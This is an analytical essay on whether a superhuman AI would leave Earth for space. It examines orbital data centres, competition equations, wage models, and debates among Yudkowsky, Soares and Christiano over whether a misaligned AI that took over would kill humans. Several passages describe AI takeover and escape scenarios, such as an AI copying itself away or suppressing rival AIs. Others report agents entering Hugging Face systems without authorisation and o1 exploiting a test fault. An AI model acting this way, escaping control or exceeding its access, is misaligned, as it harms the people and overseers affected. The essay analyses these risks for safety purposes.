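C(orbit) / C(ground) < Y(orbit) / Y(ground)

A solar panel in orbit yields about five times as much energy as one in a desert and twelve times as much as one in Britain. If it costs three times as much as a panel on the ground, orbit is better than both. If it costs twenty times as much, the AI would cover Britain before going to space. If it costs eight times as much, the AI would fill the deserts first and then build in orbit. It would have no reason to cover Britain, because space has room for an enormous number of panels, and the next one would always produce energy more cheaply there.

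This is probably the strongest argument for natural separation, because it doesn't depend on the AI being kind or on what "level" means. It does require building in orbit to become cheap enough in time, and it assumes that the AI can build there as fast as it likes. If rockets are scarce and the AI is in a hurry, it will build on worse land on Earth while it waits. The argument also covers only land for solar power, and panels in orbit can't replace a copper mine or a launch site.

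### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Companies have so far tested data centres in orbit only on a small scale, but their plans are very large. SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and told investors in June that it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that in November the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites in the United States, approved SpaceX's request to launch a million of them. The project is called Starmind.

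Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that the licence requires SpaceX to put its first satellite into orbit by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035 and all of it by 2040. Amazon, the American Astronomical Society and others asked the commission to refuse the licence, but it rejected their objections. It also said that commercial viability was outside its remit, so the licence is not evidence that the project will work.

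SpaceX is more cautious in legal documents than in public. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* reports that in January Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" achievable within two to three years. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that the technology is unproven and "may not achieve commercial viability". American law requires such warnings, and they protect companies from lawsuits, so they shouldn't count as forecasts any more than Musk's enthusiasm should.

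The design leaves little margin for heat. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives each satellite 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and up to 250 kilowatts of power, while Live Trading News gives an average of 175 kilowatts. If both sides radiate, and ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth, the radiator would have to run at roughly 80 to 95 °C at average power and 115 to 130 °C at full power. Most current chips must stay below about 100 °C. SpaceX could use chips that tolerate more heat, or run at full power only briefly, but its radiators are much smaller for their load than those in Turyshev's estimate.

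Weight is a bigger obstacle. Turyshev expects an orbital data centre to weigh between 34 and 59 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a million satellites of 175 kilowatts would weigh 7 million tonnes. By March 2026 SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total, so Starmind would need nearly a thousand times as much. If each of the company's new Starship rockets carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX would have to launch about sixteen a day from 2028 to 2040, not counting replacements for failed satellites.

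At the same 40 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev calculates that building and launching the satellites would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total to compete with data centres on the ground. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone now costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from its historical average. A NASA engineer put that average at about $18,500 per kilogram for the last three decades of the twentieth century. A 99% cut would bring launches down to $185 per kilogram, within Turyshev's limit if the satellites were also cheap enough.

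Lighter designs could also help. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips over the back of the solar array, so that the same panels collect sunlight, hold the computers and radiate heat. It describes a 16-megawatt satellite that would fit on a single Starship. Nobody has built one, and the paper calls the design "a huge undertaking".

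Turyshev thinks orbit will first make sense for computers that process data already in space, such as satellite images, or that share a communications satellite. Serving people on the ground is harder because the data has to pass through a limited number of radio or laser links. An AI that worked for its own purposes in space would have little need to send data to the ground, so its engineering problem would be easier than SpaceX's, which helps the case for separation in one respect.

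The present rush to orbit is poor evidence of where a superhuman AI would go. It is partly driven by human opposition to data centres on Earth. CBS News reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, and New Atlas describes Starmind as a way around zoning rules and permits. Turyshev adds that slow grid connections often hold up data centres on the ground, even where there is enough energy overall. An AI that people could not control would not have to wait for planning permission, so it would have less reason than SpaceX to leave.

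### Expanding without leaving

People have long known that asteroids contain huge amounts of metal, but mining companies still dig in Australia because it is cheaper. A superhuman AI would be much better than humans at travelling through space, but it would also be better at building mines and solar farms on Earth, so nearby resources would keep much of their advantage.

Expansion into space also begins with more industry on Earth. Until there are factories on the Moon or elsewhere in space, every orbital computer needs chips, metal, fuel and rockets from Earth. SpaceX, for example, invested $7.7 billion of capital in AI and $1.1 billion in its space business in the first three months of 2026, according to its own filing. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly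 because it leased out computing power. Its first AI satellites are not due until 2028, so the computers it leases are on the ground.

Firefly Aerospace (2026) has agreed with the start-up Starcloud to demonstrate AI computing in orbit around the Moon. SpaceX hopes that a presence on the Moon will eventually let it add a terawatt of computing power a year. If these plans succeed, they will make AI less dependent on Earth, but people will first have to build a great deal on Earth to carry them out.

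An AI could expand into space and still keep using Earth, because it can copy itself. It could run a solar farm in the Sahara and another in orbit, and it would give up the one on Earth only if keeping it cost more than it was worth. Advocates of separation could hope that AI's move to space would relieve Earth the way migration relieved southern New England in the nineteenth century. Farmers there cleared most of the land, then many of them left for better soil in the Midwest, and forest grew back over their fields. But they gave up those fields because a family could not work a farm in Massachusetts and another in Ohio, and an AI would not have that limit.

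This doesn't show how much land an AI would keep once it had most of its energy in space, or whether it would leave enough for humans. It does suggest that the AI would use both Earth and space for a long time before any departure.

### Fifteen doublings

AI and humans already draw on the same electricity supply. Live Trading News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Much of that went to ordinary computing such as email and video, so AI's share was smaller. The total is between 1% and 2% of the world's electricity, but data centres cluster together, so they strain local grids much more than the global figure suggests.

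The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. One percent is 1,740 terawatts, about 32,000 times what data centres used in 2025. Their use would reach that level after about fifteen doublings (2¹⁵ is 32,768). The table below gives the area of panels needed, assuming no gaps between panels and an output of 55 watts per square metre, which is what an ordinary panel produces in a desert.

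| Doublings | Average power | Area of solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 gigawatts | 1,000 km² |
| 5 | 1.8 terawatts | 32,000 km², about the size of Belgium |
| 10 | 56 terawatts | 1 million km², about the size of Egypt |
| 15 | 1,800 terawatts | 33 million km², larger than Africa |

After ten doublings, data centres would use nearly three times as much energy as humanity uses for everything today, but the land would still be mostly free of panels. Five doublings later, panels would cover more than a fifth of it. So a resource can look abundant for most of the time it takes to exhaust it.

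The International Energy Agency expects demand of about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would mean one doubling in a little over five years. At that pace, fifteen doublings would take nearly eighty years. This calculation is not a forecast, because demand could level off long before then, or a superhuman AI could build much faster. telegraph-stego also points out that AI models are becoming more efficient and expects them to need less infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *What Will Emerge* that AI grows exactly to the limit of the available energy. If efficiency reduces total demand, AI will compete less with humans, but it will also have less reason to go to the stars.

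Moving AI to orbit is unlikely to relieve the pressure soon. If SpaceX meets its 2035 deadline, it will have about 17.5 gigawatts of AI in space. Turyshev gives projections that data centres in the United States alone will add 17 to 46 gigawatts from 2023 to 2028. So even on SpaceX's schedule, most AI would still be on the ground in the mid-2030s.

AI and humans currently share computer systems as well as energy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had entered the computer systems of the company Hugging Face without authorisation during an evaluation.

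### The replacement problem

If a superhuman AI left Earth and never troubled anyone, its developer would have lost a product and would want another. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI.

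An AI that escapes by copying itself leaves the original files behind, so developers could retrain those files until they got a version that stayed, without starting again. If each attempt has a probability p of producing an AI that leaves, developers need an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts to get one that stays, or ten attempts if nine out of ten AIs leave. The AIs' preference for leaving would then have little effect on the number of powerful AIs on Earth, which would depend on people's demand for them.

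This greatly weakens natural separation as a source of safety. Even if most possible superhuman AIs would leave Earth, we could still end up sharing it with one that didn't. Some might stay because they were helpful, and others because they wanted something here.

Orbital data centres don't avoid the problem, because an AI hundreds of kilometres away could still be closely involved in human affairs. SpaceX plans to connect its AI satellites to people around the world through Starlink, and it would replace any satellite that stopped answering customers.

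Yudkowsky adds that developers select for persistence, because persistent systems solve harder problems. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Testers asked it to break into a piece of software, which failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model looked around, found another fault that let it start the software, and made the software print the answer. He thinks an easygoing AI would be less profitable, so even if one company stopped after building one, a competitor would keep going.

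The best reply comes from Schmidhuber's claim that an AI without the freedom to choose its own goals will never be as clever as one that has it. If he is right, and if every AI with this freedom leaves, the ones that stay will be weaker tools that humans can perhaps manage. But he gives no proof of his claim, and almost every AI with this freedom would have to leave, because even one that found something on Earth worth staying for could be too clever for humans to manage.

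Replacement also gives the departing AI a motive to interfere with humans. It could expect them to build another superhuman AI, which might compete with it for space. Even if it were indifferent to humans, it might therefore stop them from building a rival, either before leaving or by coming back later.

### Can the series' advice work during the transition?

telegraph-stego calls the transition period "the only real problem", but the series gives three different kinds of advice about it.

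telegraph-stego, in *What To Do. Strategy at Every Level of Management*, the third part, treats the power to determine what AI optimises as the only kind that matters. The agreements on this are due within ten years, and the move to space between ten and thirty years from now. *The Observer's Trap*, the fourth part, rejects control but still asks for audits and treaties. In *The Last Biological Engineer*, the fifth part, telegraph-stego describes the divergence as "a past event to recognize" and denies that it is a future event to prepare for.

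The fifth part's evidence is that AI systems already help to design chips, run electricity grids, write code and train their successors. This shows that AI needs less human direction for some steps, but not that it has stopped using the same land and electricity as people, which is what separation means in the fourth part. Both parts could be true if becoming independent is different from leaving, but an increasingly independent AI would then still be on Earth, and there would be a great deal to prepare for.

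telegraph-stego says that two observations could refute the claim of a fork. One is AI stalling permanently at the human level, and the other is the discovery of a mature civilisation that relies on mass more than on information. Nobody could observe a permanent stall, since progress might always resume, and nobody has found any other civilisation. A more useful test would be whether AI's use of land and power on Earth starts to fall while its total computing power continues to rise. At present both are rising.

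The third and fourth parts can be reconciled. Current models are not superhuman, so people may still be able to influence them. People could use this period to agree on goals and build in orbit, so that they no longer need control by the time it becomes impossible. The plan is sensible in outline, but it would be hard to carry out if telegraph-stego's other claims are true.

One difficulty is the timetable. If AI became superhuman by 2028, as Amodei forecasts, and left for space sometime between 2036 and 2056, humans would live alongside superhuman AI on Earth for eight to twenty-eight years. According to telegraph-stego, control is impossible during those years. telegraph-stego also says that nobody will know when the change happens, so people could not plan around it.

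An agreement on AI's goals is useful only if someone can check that the systems have them. If the inspectors are like telegraph-stego's mouse with a brain scanner, a treaty and access to the model's weights would not help them understand what they see. And if people gave a superhuman AI goals that made it safe, they would have solved the alignment problem, and where the AI was located would matter much less.

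telegraph-stego's concession that partial control works offers a way out. A good deal of partial control doesn't involve understanding AI at all. Governments can refuse planning permission for a data centre, ration electricity or fine a company whose agents break into other people's computers. These measures act on the people and firms that own AI, and they work as long as AI depends on them. Yudkowsky makes a related point when he says that the answer to competition between developers would have to be an international treaty that shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

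Surviving the transition period therefore requires control, though perhaps not the complete control that telegraph-stego rejects. People would have to limit how much land and power AI took, stop systems that caused serious harm, and restrain developers who wanted to build the next one too early. They would have to keep doing this as the systems got better at avoiding control.

Moving AI into space would reduce the competition for land, but it would also gradually remove this source of control. Satellites wear out, and a constellation that received no replacements from the ground would fail within years, so humans would keep some power over it until AI could make chips and spacecraft in space without their help. After that, an AI could leave for good, or it could use its new factories to take what it wanted from Earth. People would have to influence that choice beforehand, in the last years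 of the transition, when the AI would be more capable than ever and human control, according to telegraph-stego, would already have failed.

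## Would an indifferent AI elsewhere leave humans enough to live on?

Even if humans get through the transition period and a superhuman AI then draws most of its energy from space, people would still need sunlight, land and food. Under natural separation, they would have to get these without the AI caring whether they did. An indifferent AI has no reason to give up even a little for them. Advocates expect humans to meet these needs easily because the solar system is so large, but its size only means that the AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth.

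### The price of a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a reply to enthusiasts for faster AI development, who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because there is so much else to use. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. For the Earth to get any sunlight, the AI would have to leave a hole. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the Earth receives this share of the Sun's light:

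πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r at 6,370 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares leaving the hole to a gift of $77 from Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger just because he is rich. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault gives money away, but argues that Arnault pays for things he wants, and that being rich doesn't make him want any particular thing. Similarly, an AI with no interest in humans would lose a little energy by leaving the hole and gain nothing.

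The comparison is unfair in one respect, because humans would only be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Most people think it is much worse to steal $77 than to refuse to give it. But that is a moral distinction, and an indifferent AI would respect it only if it had some other reason to.

While there is still plenty of free space around the Sun, an AI can avoid shading Earth with its next collector and lose no energy. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight reduces the AI's energy supply only when it has used nearly all the other good places, so Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that wants an enormous amount of energy.

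### Would any AI want that much?

Yudkowsky says openly that he is assuming this. His quickest reason is that developers who got an AI with modest wants would build another one. He also argues that a single AI with larger wants would be enough to cause the problem, just as Elon Musk exists even though plenty of people stop working once they have a million dollars.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there are a thousand AIs, and 999 of them are content with one gigawatt each forever. The last one also starts with a gigawatt but doubles its supply every year. After ten years it uses more than all the others together, and after thirty it uses about six times the energy of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Knowing that the typical AI is harmless is therefore little help in predicting who will own the collectors.

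Yudkowsky's other reasons are about how developers make AI capable. He compares the persistence they reward to that of Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. He thinks a version that let its opponent have one or two would be no simpler to build. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because a program that aims only to win can play carelessly once the win is safe. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, often gave up points late in games it was sure to win. However, AlphaGo's goal had a natural limit, since it could not do better than win, and an AI's goals in the world might not have one.

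He adds that an AI with modest wants could build one that wants much more, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred wants, at least one of them would probably benefit from a bit more energy. None of this proves that an AI will try to use the whole Sun. But natural separation has to keep humans safe from every AI that exists, and it would be odd to assume that all of them will have modest wants.

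### How much overlap can humans survive?

The competitive exclusion principle, which Bardi applies to AI, comes with some simple mathematics. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one of them died out. When he put the loser with a third species that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, both survived, though in smaller numbers than either reached alone. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had already written down equations for this kind of competition. For humans and AI they would be:

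dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + aA) / K_H)

dA/dt = r_A A (1 − (A + bH) / K_A)

H is the number of humans and A is the amount of AI, measured, say, in computers that each use a kilowatt. r_H and r_A are their growth rates when there is plenty of room. The carrying capacities, K_H and K_A, are how many humans and how much AI the environment could support without the other. a and b measure niche overlap, which is how much the two draw on the same limited resources. An extra unit of AI leaves humans as badly off as an extra human would if a is 1, and has no effect on them if a is 0.

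Now suppose that AI has reached its capacity, K_A, and only a few humans are left. H is then close to zero, and the bracket in the human equation becomes 1 − aK_A/K_H. The human population can recover only if this is positive, which means:

a < K_H / K_A

If the AI capacity is 1,000 times the human one, the overlap must be below 0.001 for humans to survive alongside AI. Humans could also survive by keeping AI from growing in the first place, but each human would then have to hold AI back more than 1,000 times as much as another unit of AI does.

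If humans have almost no effect on AI, their population settles at K_H − aK_A, or at zero if that is negative. This table gives the result when the Earth could support ten billion people without AI:

| AI capacity relative to human capacity | Overlap of 0.0001 | Overlap of 0.0005 | Overlap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 9.9 billion people | 9.5 billion | 9 billion |
| 1,000 times | 9 billion | 5 billion | 0 |
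| 10,000 times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overlap of 0.0001 looks completely safe in the first row and fairly safe in the second, but humans die out in the third. Only zero overlap is safe at every size of AI, because with any constant overlap above zero, humans die out once the AI reaches size K_H/a.

An advocate of separation can reasonably reply that the overlap won't stay constant. If all the new AI is in space and takes nothing that humans need, the average effect of a unit of AI on humans falls as AI grows. The lower cost of solar power in orbit gives some reason to expect the overlap in land use to fall this way. But the overlap has to fall at least as fast as AI capacity rises, for as long as AI keeps growing.

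An indifferent AI might not leave humans enough sunlight. Suppose humans could use all the light that reaches the Earth (K_H), while AI could use all the light of the Sun (K_A). If the AI spreads its collectors evenly in every direction around the Sun, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light they absorb would otherwise have reached the Earth. This overlap is tiny, but it exactly equals K_H/K_A, so humans have no sunlight left once the collectors form a complete sphere.

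The equations describe organisms that multiply until something stops them, and they are a poor fit for anything that plans. Even humans don't really fit them, since people in rich countries have plenty of food but fewer children. An AI could buy up a mine decades before it needed the metal, which would hurt humans sooner than the equations predict. It could also decide to limit its own growth, which the equations don't allow for.

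An AI that plans ahead might also act against humans just to stop them from building a rival, so zero overlap is not enough. In the 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, MIRI president Nate Soares argues that killing humans would be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owns against the next superintelligence. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that several superintelligent guards for every human would not take many resources compared with feeding that human. If so, safety would be a reason to guard people, and an AI would kill them only if it saw no point in providing guards.

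### Shading and waste heat

An AI could also block sunlight from reaching the Earth by accident. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so a collector closer to the Sun than the Earth is will sometimes pass between the two. If a swarm of collectors has orbits of every tilt and covers 1% of the sky as seen from the Sun, it will block about 1% of the Earth's sunlight on average.

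If the AI took 1% of the Sun's light, it would have about 22 million times as much energy as the Earth receives, and the Earth would cool by a degree or two. Humans could probably live with that. But in a climate simulation that Aiko Voigt and Jochem Marotzke published in 2010, the oceans froze over completely when sunlight fell by somewhere between 6% and 9%. So humans could freeze while more than 90% of the Sun's light was still unused. The AI could easily prevent this by turning each collector edge-on as it passed in front of the Earth, but it would need a reason to do so.

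Collectors further out than the Earth wouldn't block its sunlight, but they would give off heat. A complete sphere has to radiate the Sun's energy outward as infrared, which at twice the Earth's distance comes to about 340 watts per square metre of the sphere. If the inside is as warm as the outside, the sphere adds about as much energy as the Earth now gets from the Sun on average, and the Earth becomes far too hot to live on. Mirrors or insulation could solve this, but again the AI would need a reason to install them.

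Soares also mentions burning living things for fuel. He recalls that a square metre of the biosphere contains about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. It seems about right for land. But all life on Earth contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives out in 60 millionths of a second. That would be negligible for an AI with a Dyson sphere, but it might matter to an AI that was still on Earth and short of time.

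Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues under the same post that the by-products of rapid industrialisation on Earth are a more important and more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere. He is probably right to rank them this way, since the industry on Earth would come first.

### Could humans pay for their sunlight?

Humans might be able to buy sunlight from an AI that won't give it to them. Economists have known since David Ricardo that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. The MIRI essay gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants thirty of both, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades thirty buns for fifteen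 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania gains by specialising in hot dogs, which are its comparative advantage because that is where it is least far behind.

The calculation assumes that the people of Sylvania stay alive whatever they earn, and that Freedonia can't take their land. Suppose a family sells its work to an AI for 10 units of electricity a day, and its food costs 3. If the AI finds a new use for farmland, the price of the same food might rise to 20. The family would still gain from trade, because 10 units are better than none, but it would starve because it could no longer buy enough food.

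This is roughly why the number of horses in the United States collapsed. After the car arrived, a horse could still pull a cart and still had a comparative advantage in something, but its work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding it. Soares points out that the horses that remain without an economic use are there because some people like horses. People have advantages that horses lacked, such as owning land and being able to go to court, but these help only if the AI respects property and courts.

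### Restrepo's model of wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens to wages when machines can do all work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every job if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Any amount of work X can then come from human labour L or from computing power Q:

X = L + Q / c

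Here c is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. It may be very high for a job like therapy, but it is finite.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, does not. Comparative advantage might suggest that AI should do some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to people. But the human part would then stay the same size while the AI part grew, and the human part would hold everything back. So AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes:

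Y = A(Q + E)

A worker earns A × c, where A is the output from one unit of computing power and c is the amount of computing power the worker saves. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, because computing power is scarce enough to be worth saving. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than automating it would cost.

Workers' share of all income is E / (Q + E), where E is the computing power of their brains and Q is that of computers, so the share shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo's highest figure for a human brain is 10¹⁸ operations per second, which gives ten billion people a total of about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would leave workers with about one part in 10²⁶ of all income. They would not necessarily be poor, because total income would be immense.

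In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the model as a formal version of the idea that an AI would trade with humans as humans might trade with ants. Even the most capable trader has other things to do, so there may be something worth paying the ants for.

The model's most encouraging result is that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo proves it by imagining a kind of separation. A small group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. If wages outside the zone were lower than the value of what those workers could produce inside it, moving there would raise total output. But the model assumes that markets already maximize output, so wages outside can't be lower.

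Restrepo says this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Here, those resources are land and sunlight. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and people to earn income from the land they own. That income would help landowners more than their tenants, and it depends on the AI recognising their ownership.

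Rough figures for food show how much less a person's work could be worth to an AI than the land that feeds them. Feeding a 100-watt body takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight, because crops turn at most about 1% of it into food. Solar panels on the same land would produce about 2,000 watts of electricity. If an AI could do a person's job with 20 watts, which is what a human brain uses, that electricity would be enough for 100 such jobs, so the person's work would be worth a hundredth of what the AI could get from the land. If the AI needed 2,000 watts for the same job, the person's work would be worth as much as the AI could get from the land.

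Distance helps humans because, if solar power from orbit is cheap enough, the AI won't pay much for farmland and food stays affordable. But this protection weakens as the price difference between orbital power and power generated on farmland shrinks.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) is more pessimistic about wages. It treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers, so output depends on ordinary capital K and the sum of labour L and machines M. It predicts that the value of labour falls as machines accumulate. For example, if output is √(K(L + M)), and the total of workers and machines rises sixteenfold while K stays the same, wages fall to a quarter. Wages would not fall if K grew just as fast or technology improved enough. The two models disagree mainly because Restrepo's basic version has no input like K that could become scarce as computing power grows.

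### When the stronger party can simply take

Trade also requires that neither side can simply take what it wants. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, drops this assumption. It models a "jungle" in which everyone has a certain strength and can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and always benefits from having more, the model's only stable outcome is that the AI takes everything.

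Gans then makes strength expensive. The AI starts with none and has to spend resources to get it. If f(s) is what a human of strength s owns and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses y to make this as large as possible:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next stronger human owns more resources than the AI uses up in overpowering them. If this holds for every human, the AI ends up with everything, provided that what it takes from weaker humans is enough to let it attack stronger ones. If it stops holding at some level of strength, the humans above that level keep what they have.

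Distance can therefore also help because an AI based in space might find that taking over a well-defended country would use more resources than it would gain. But humans can't defend sunlight in the same way, because the AI would intercept it millions of kilometres from the Earth.

Gans argues that an AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then face the same control problem that humans do. If it built a power-seeking AI, that AI would become stronger than its builder and take its resources. The paperclip AI would therefore never build one. It would get what it needs through voluntary trade, and its existence couldn't make humans worse off.

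The result depends heavily on the first assumption. An AI that could improve itself and keep its goals would face no threat from an assistant, and Gans says he can't settle whether that is possible. Even if the result holds, humans could still build a power-seeking AI themselves, and Gans says the paper is not really a call for complacency. The result is also of limited use to advocates of separation, because an AI too cautious to become powerful might be too cautious to build the machines that would take it to the stars.

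### Wants that level off

A different reply is that an AI with plenty of resources would eventually stop wanting more. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that extra resources become less and less useful, so advanced societies may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. This could explain why we see no sign of them.

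But even if every further unit of energy is worth half as much to the AI as the last, the AI still gives up something by sparing the Earth, and an indifferent AI has no reason to do that. Only an AI that gets no benefit at all from more energy would leave the sunlight alone because it didn't want it.

An AI may keep using resources even if its goal has an obvious end. Gans repeats an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may go on using resources to check.

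The amount that would satisfy the AI also matters. An AI content with a few gigawatts could live on Earth without causing much trouble. One content with a third of the Earth's sunlight would be much worse, because it would take a great deal from humans and might have no need to go into space. This reply doesn't require the AI to care about humans, but distance does little to support it.

### Humans as a source of knowledge

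Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by their origins, which suggests that they might keep humans to study them. Shulman also mentions science among the practical reasons an AI might keep some people alive.

An AI that kept humans out of curiosity probably wouldn't need many of them. A pollster can learn most of what a country thinks by asking about a thousand people, and an AI could keep recordings, genetic samples and brain scans of the rest. It could also keep copies of what it had learned from a person without keeping the person. Its curiosity might not protect the people it did keep, since scientists value mice highly as a source of knowledge but usually harm or kill them. Humans would be safest if the AI wanted to see how their civilisation developed on its own, which would need many people and little interference. But that AI wouldn't be indifferent, because it would have to keep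 watching humans, and its interest would be closer to a wish for them to flourish than to curiosity.

### A very slight concern

The best reply to Yudkowsky accepts that a completely indifferent AI would not spare the Earth, and denies that AI will be completely indifferent. In the discussion of Soares's post, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Most of the cost of sparing them would come from delay, because the AI would have to industrialise slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable. He thinks this would take it about a month longer. (For comparison, a month is about six trillionths of the age of the universe.)

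Leaving humans enough to live on would take so little of an AI's resources that almost any preference about humans would decide whether it did so. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on protecting nature and other things that bring them no profit. An AI's preferences are likely to be messy, so he thinks it would be strange to be confident that none of them favoured the civilisation that created it.

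Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it gets more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. He also doubts that an AI that cared slightly would do what we want. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another discussion with Christiano, he considers paying $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish. He might do it, but he would rather spend the same $5 on satisfying them in a way that also led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI with similar feelings about us might keep something it considered an improvement on humans.

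Another participant says they like chickens, loathe factory farming and would spend a large part of their resources to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. People can be kind to existing animals without wanting the species to continue.

Christiano answers that humans can talk. If people tried to help a weaker species and its members objected that the help was as bad as death, most people would try something else, and might just leave the species alone. This seems right about most people, but applying it to AI is a guess. The disagreement is about whether slight concern for a creature normally includes listening to it, and humans are the only sufficiently capable minds we have as evidence.

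Another participant asks why an AI that can pick up a trace of human kindness couldn't also pick up a trace of the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He is arguing only against the prediction that an AI will kill humans because it doesn't care about them at all.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave rough probabilities in the discussion of Soares's post for what happens if a misaligned AI takes over. He first put the chance that it kills more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered this to about 20%, with about a 40% chance that it kills more than half. His reasons include that the AI might be slightly kind, and that aliens or other powerful beings might reward it for sparing its creators. He adds that it would be insane to depend on any of this.

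Distance helps in these arguments only by reducing the share of its resources that an AI would give up to spare humans. Yudkowsky asks why anyone who expected an AI to care would need the solar system to be large, since eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a share about 10,000 times as large as the one an AI with a Dyson sphere would give up by leaving a hole to let that sunlight through. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would leave the hole, but it wouldn't provide the 800 gigawatts if the Earth's sunlight were all it had. So abundance can make a very small amount of care sufficient, but some care is still necessary.

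Even a caring AI might be unable to risk a delay. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. Waiting a few days would make almost no difference to AI as a whole, but it could make one side lose a war, and an AI slightly fond of humans might sacrifice them to avoid losing.

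## What could pass between the two levels, and who would keep them apart?

An indifferent AI has no reason to leave humans enough to live on, so people, AI systems or both may have to arrange the separation. *What To Do*, by telegraph-stego, recommends moving AI's computers into space. That would settle where the machines go, but not what may pass between them and people, or who would stop everything else. Writers addressing other problems have worked out parts of an answer.

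### A boundary between agents

The most abstract design comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who thinks that theories of rational behaviour neglect the boundaries of living things. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, his examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. He gives a mathematical definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), where he divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

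- Vₜ, the viscera, is the inside of the living system.
- Aₜ, the active boundary, is the part of its edge that the inside mainly controls, such as a person's hands and voice.
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, is the part of its edge that the outside mainly controls, such as the eyes and ears.
- Eₜ, the environment, is everything else.

With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

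Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

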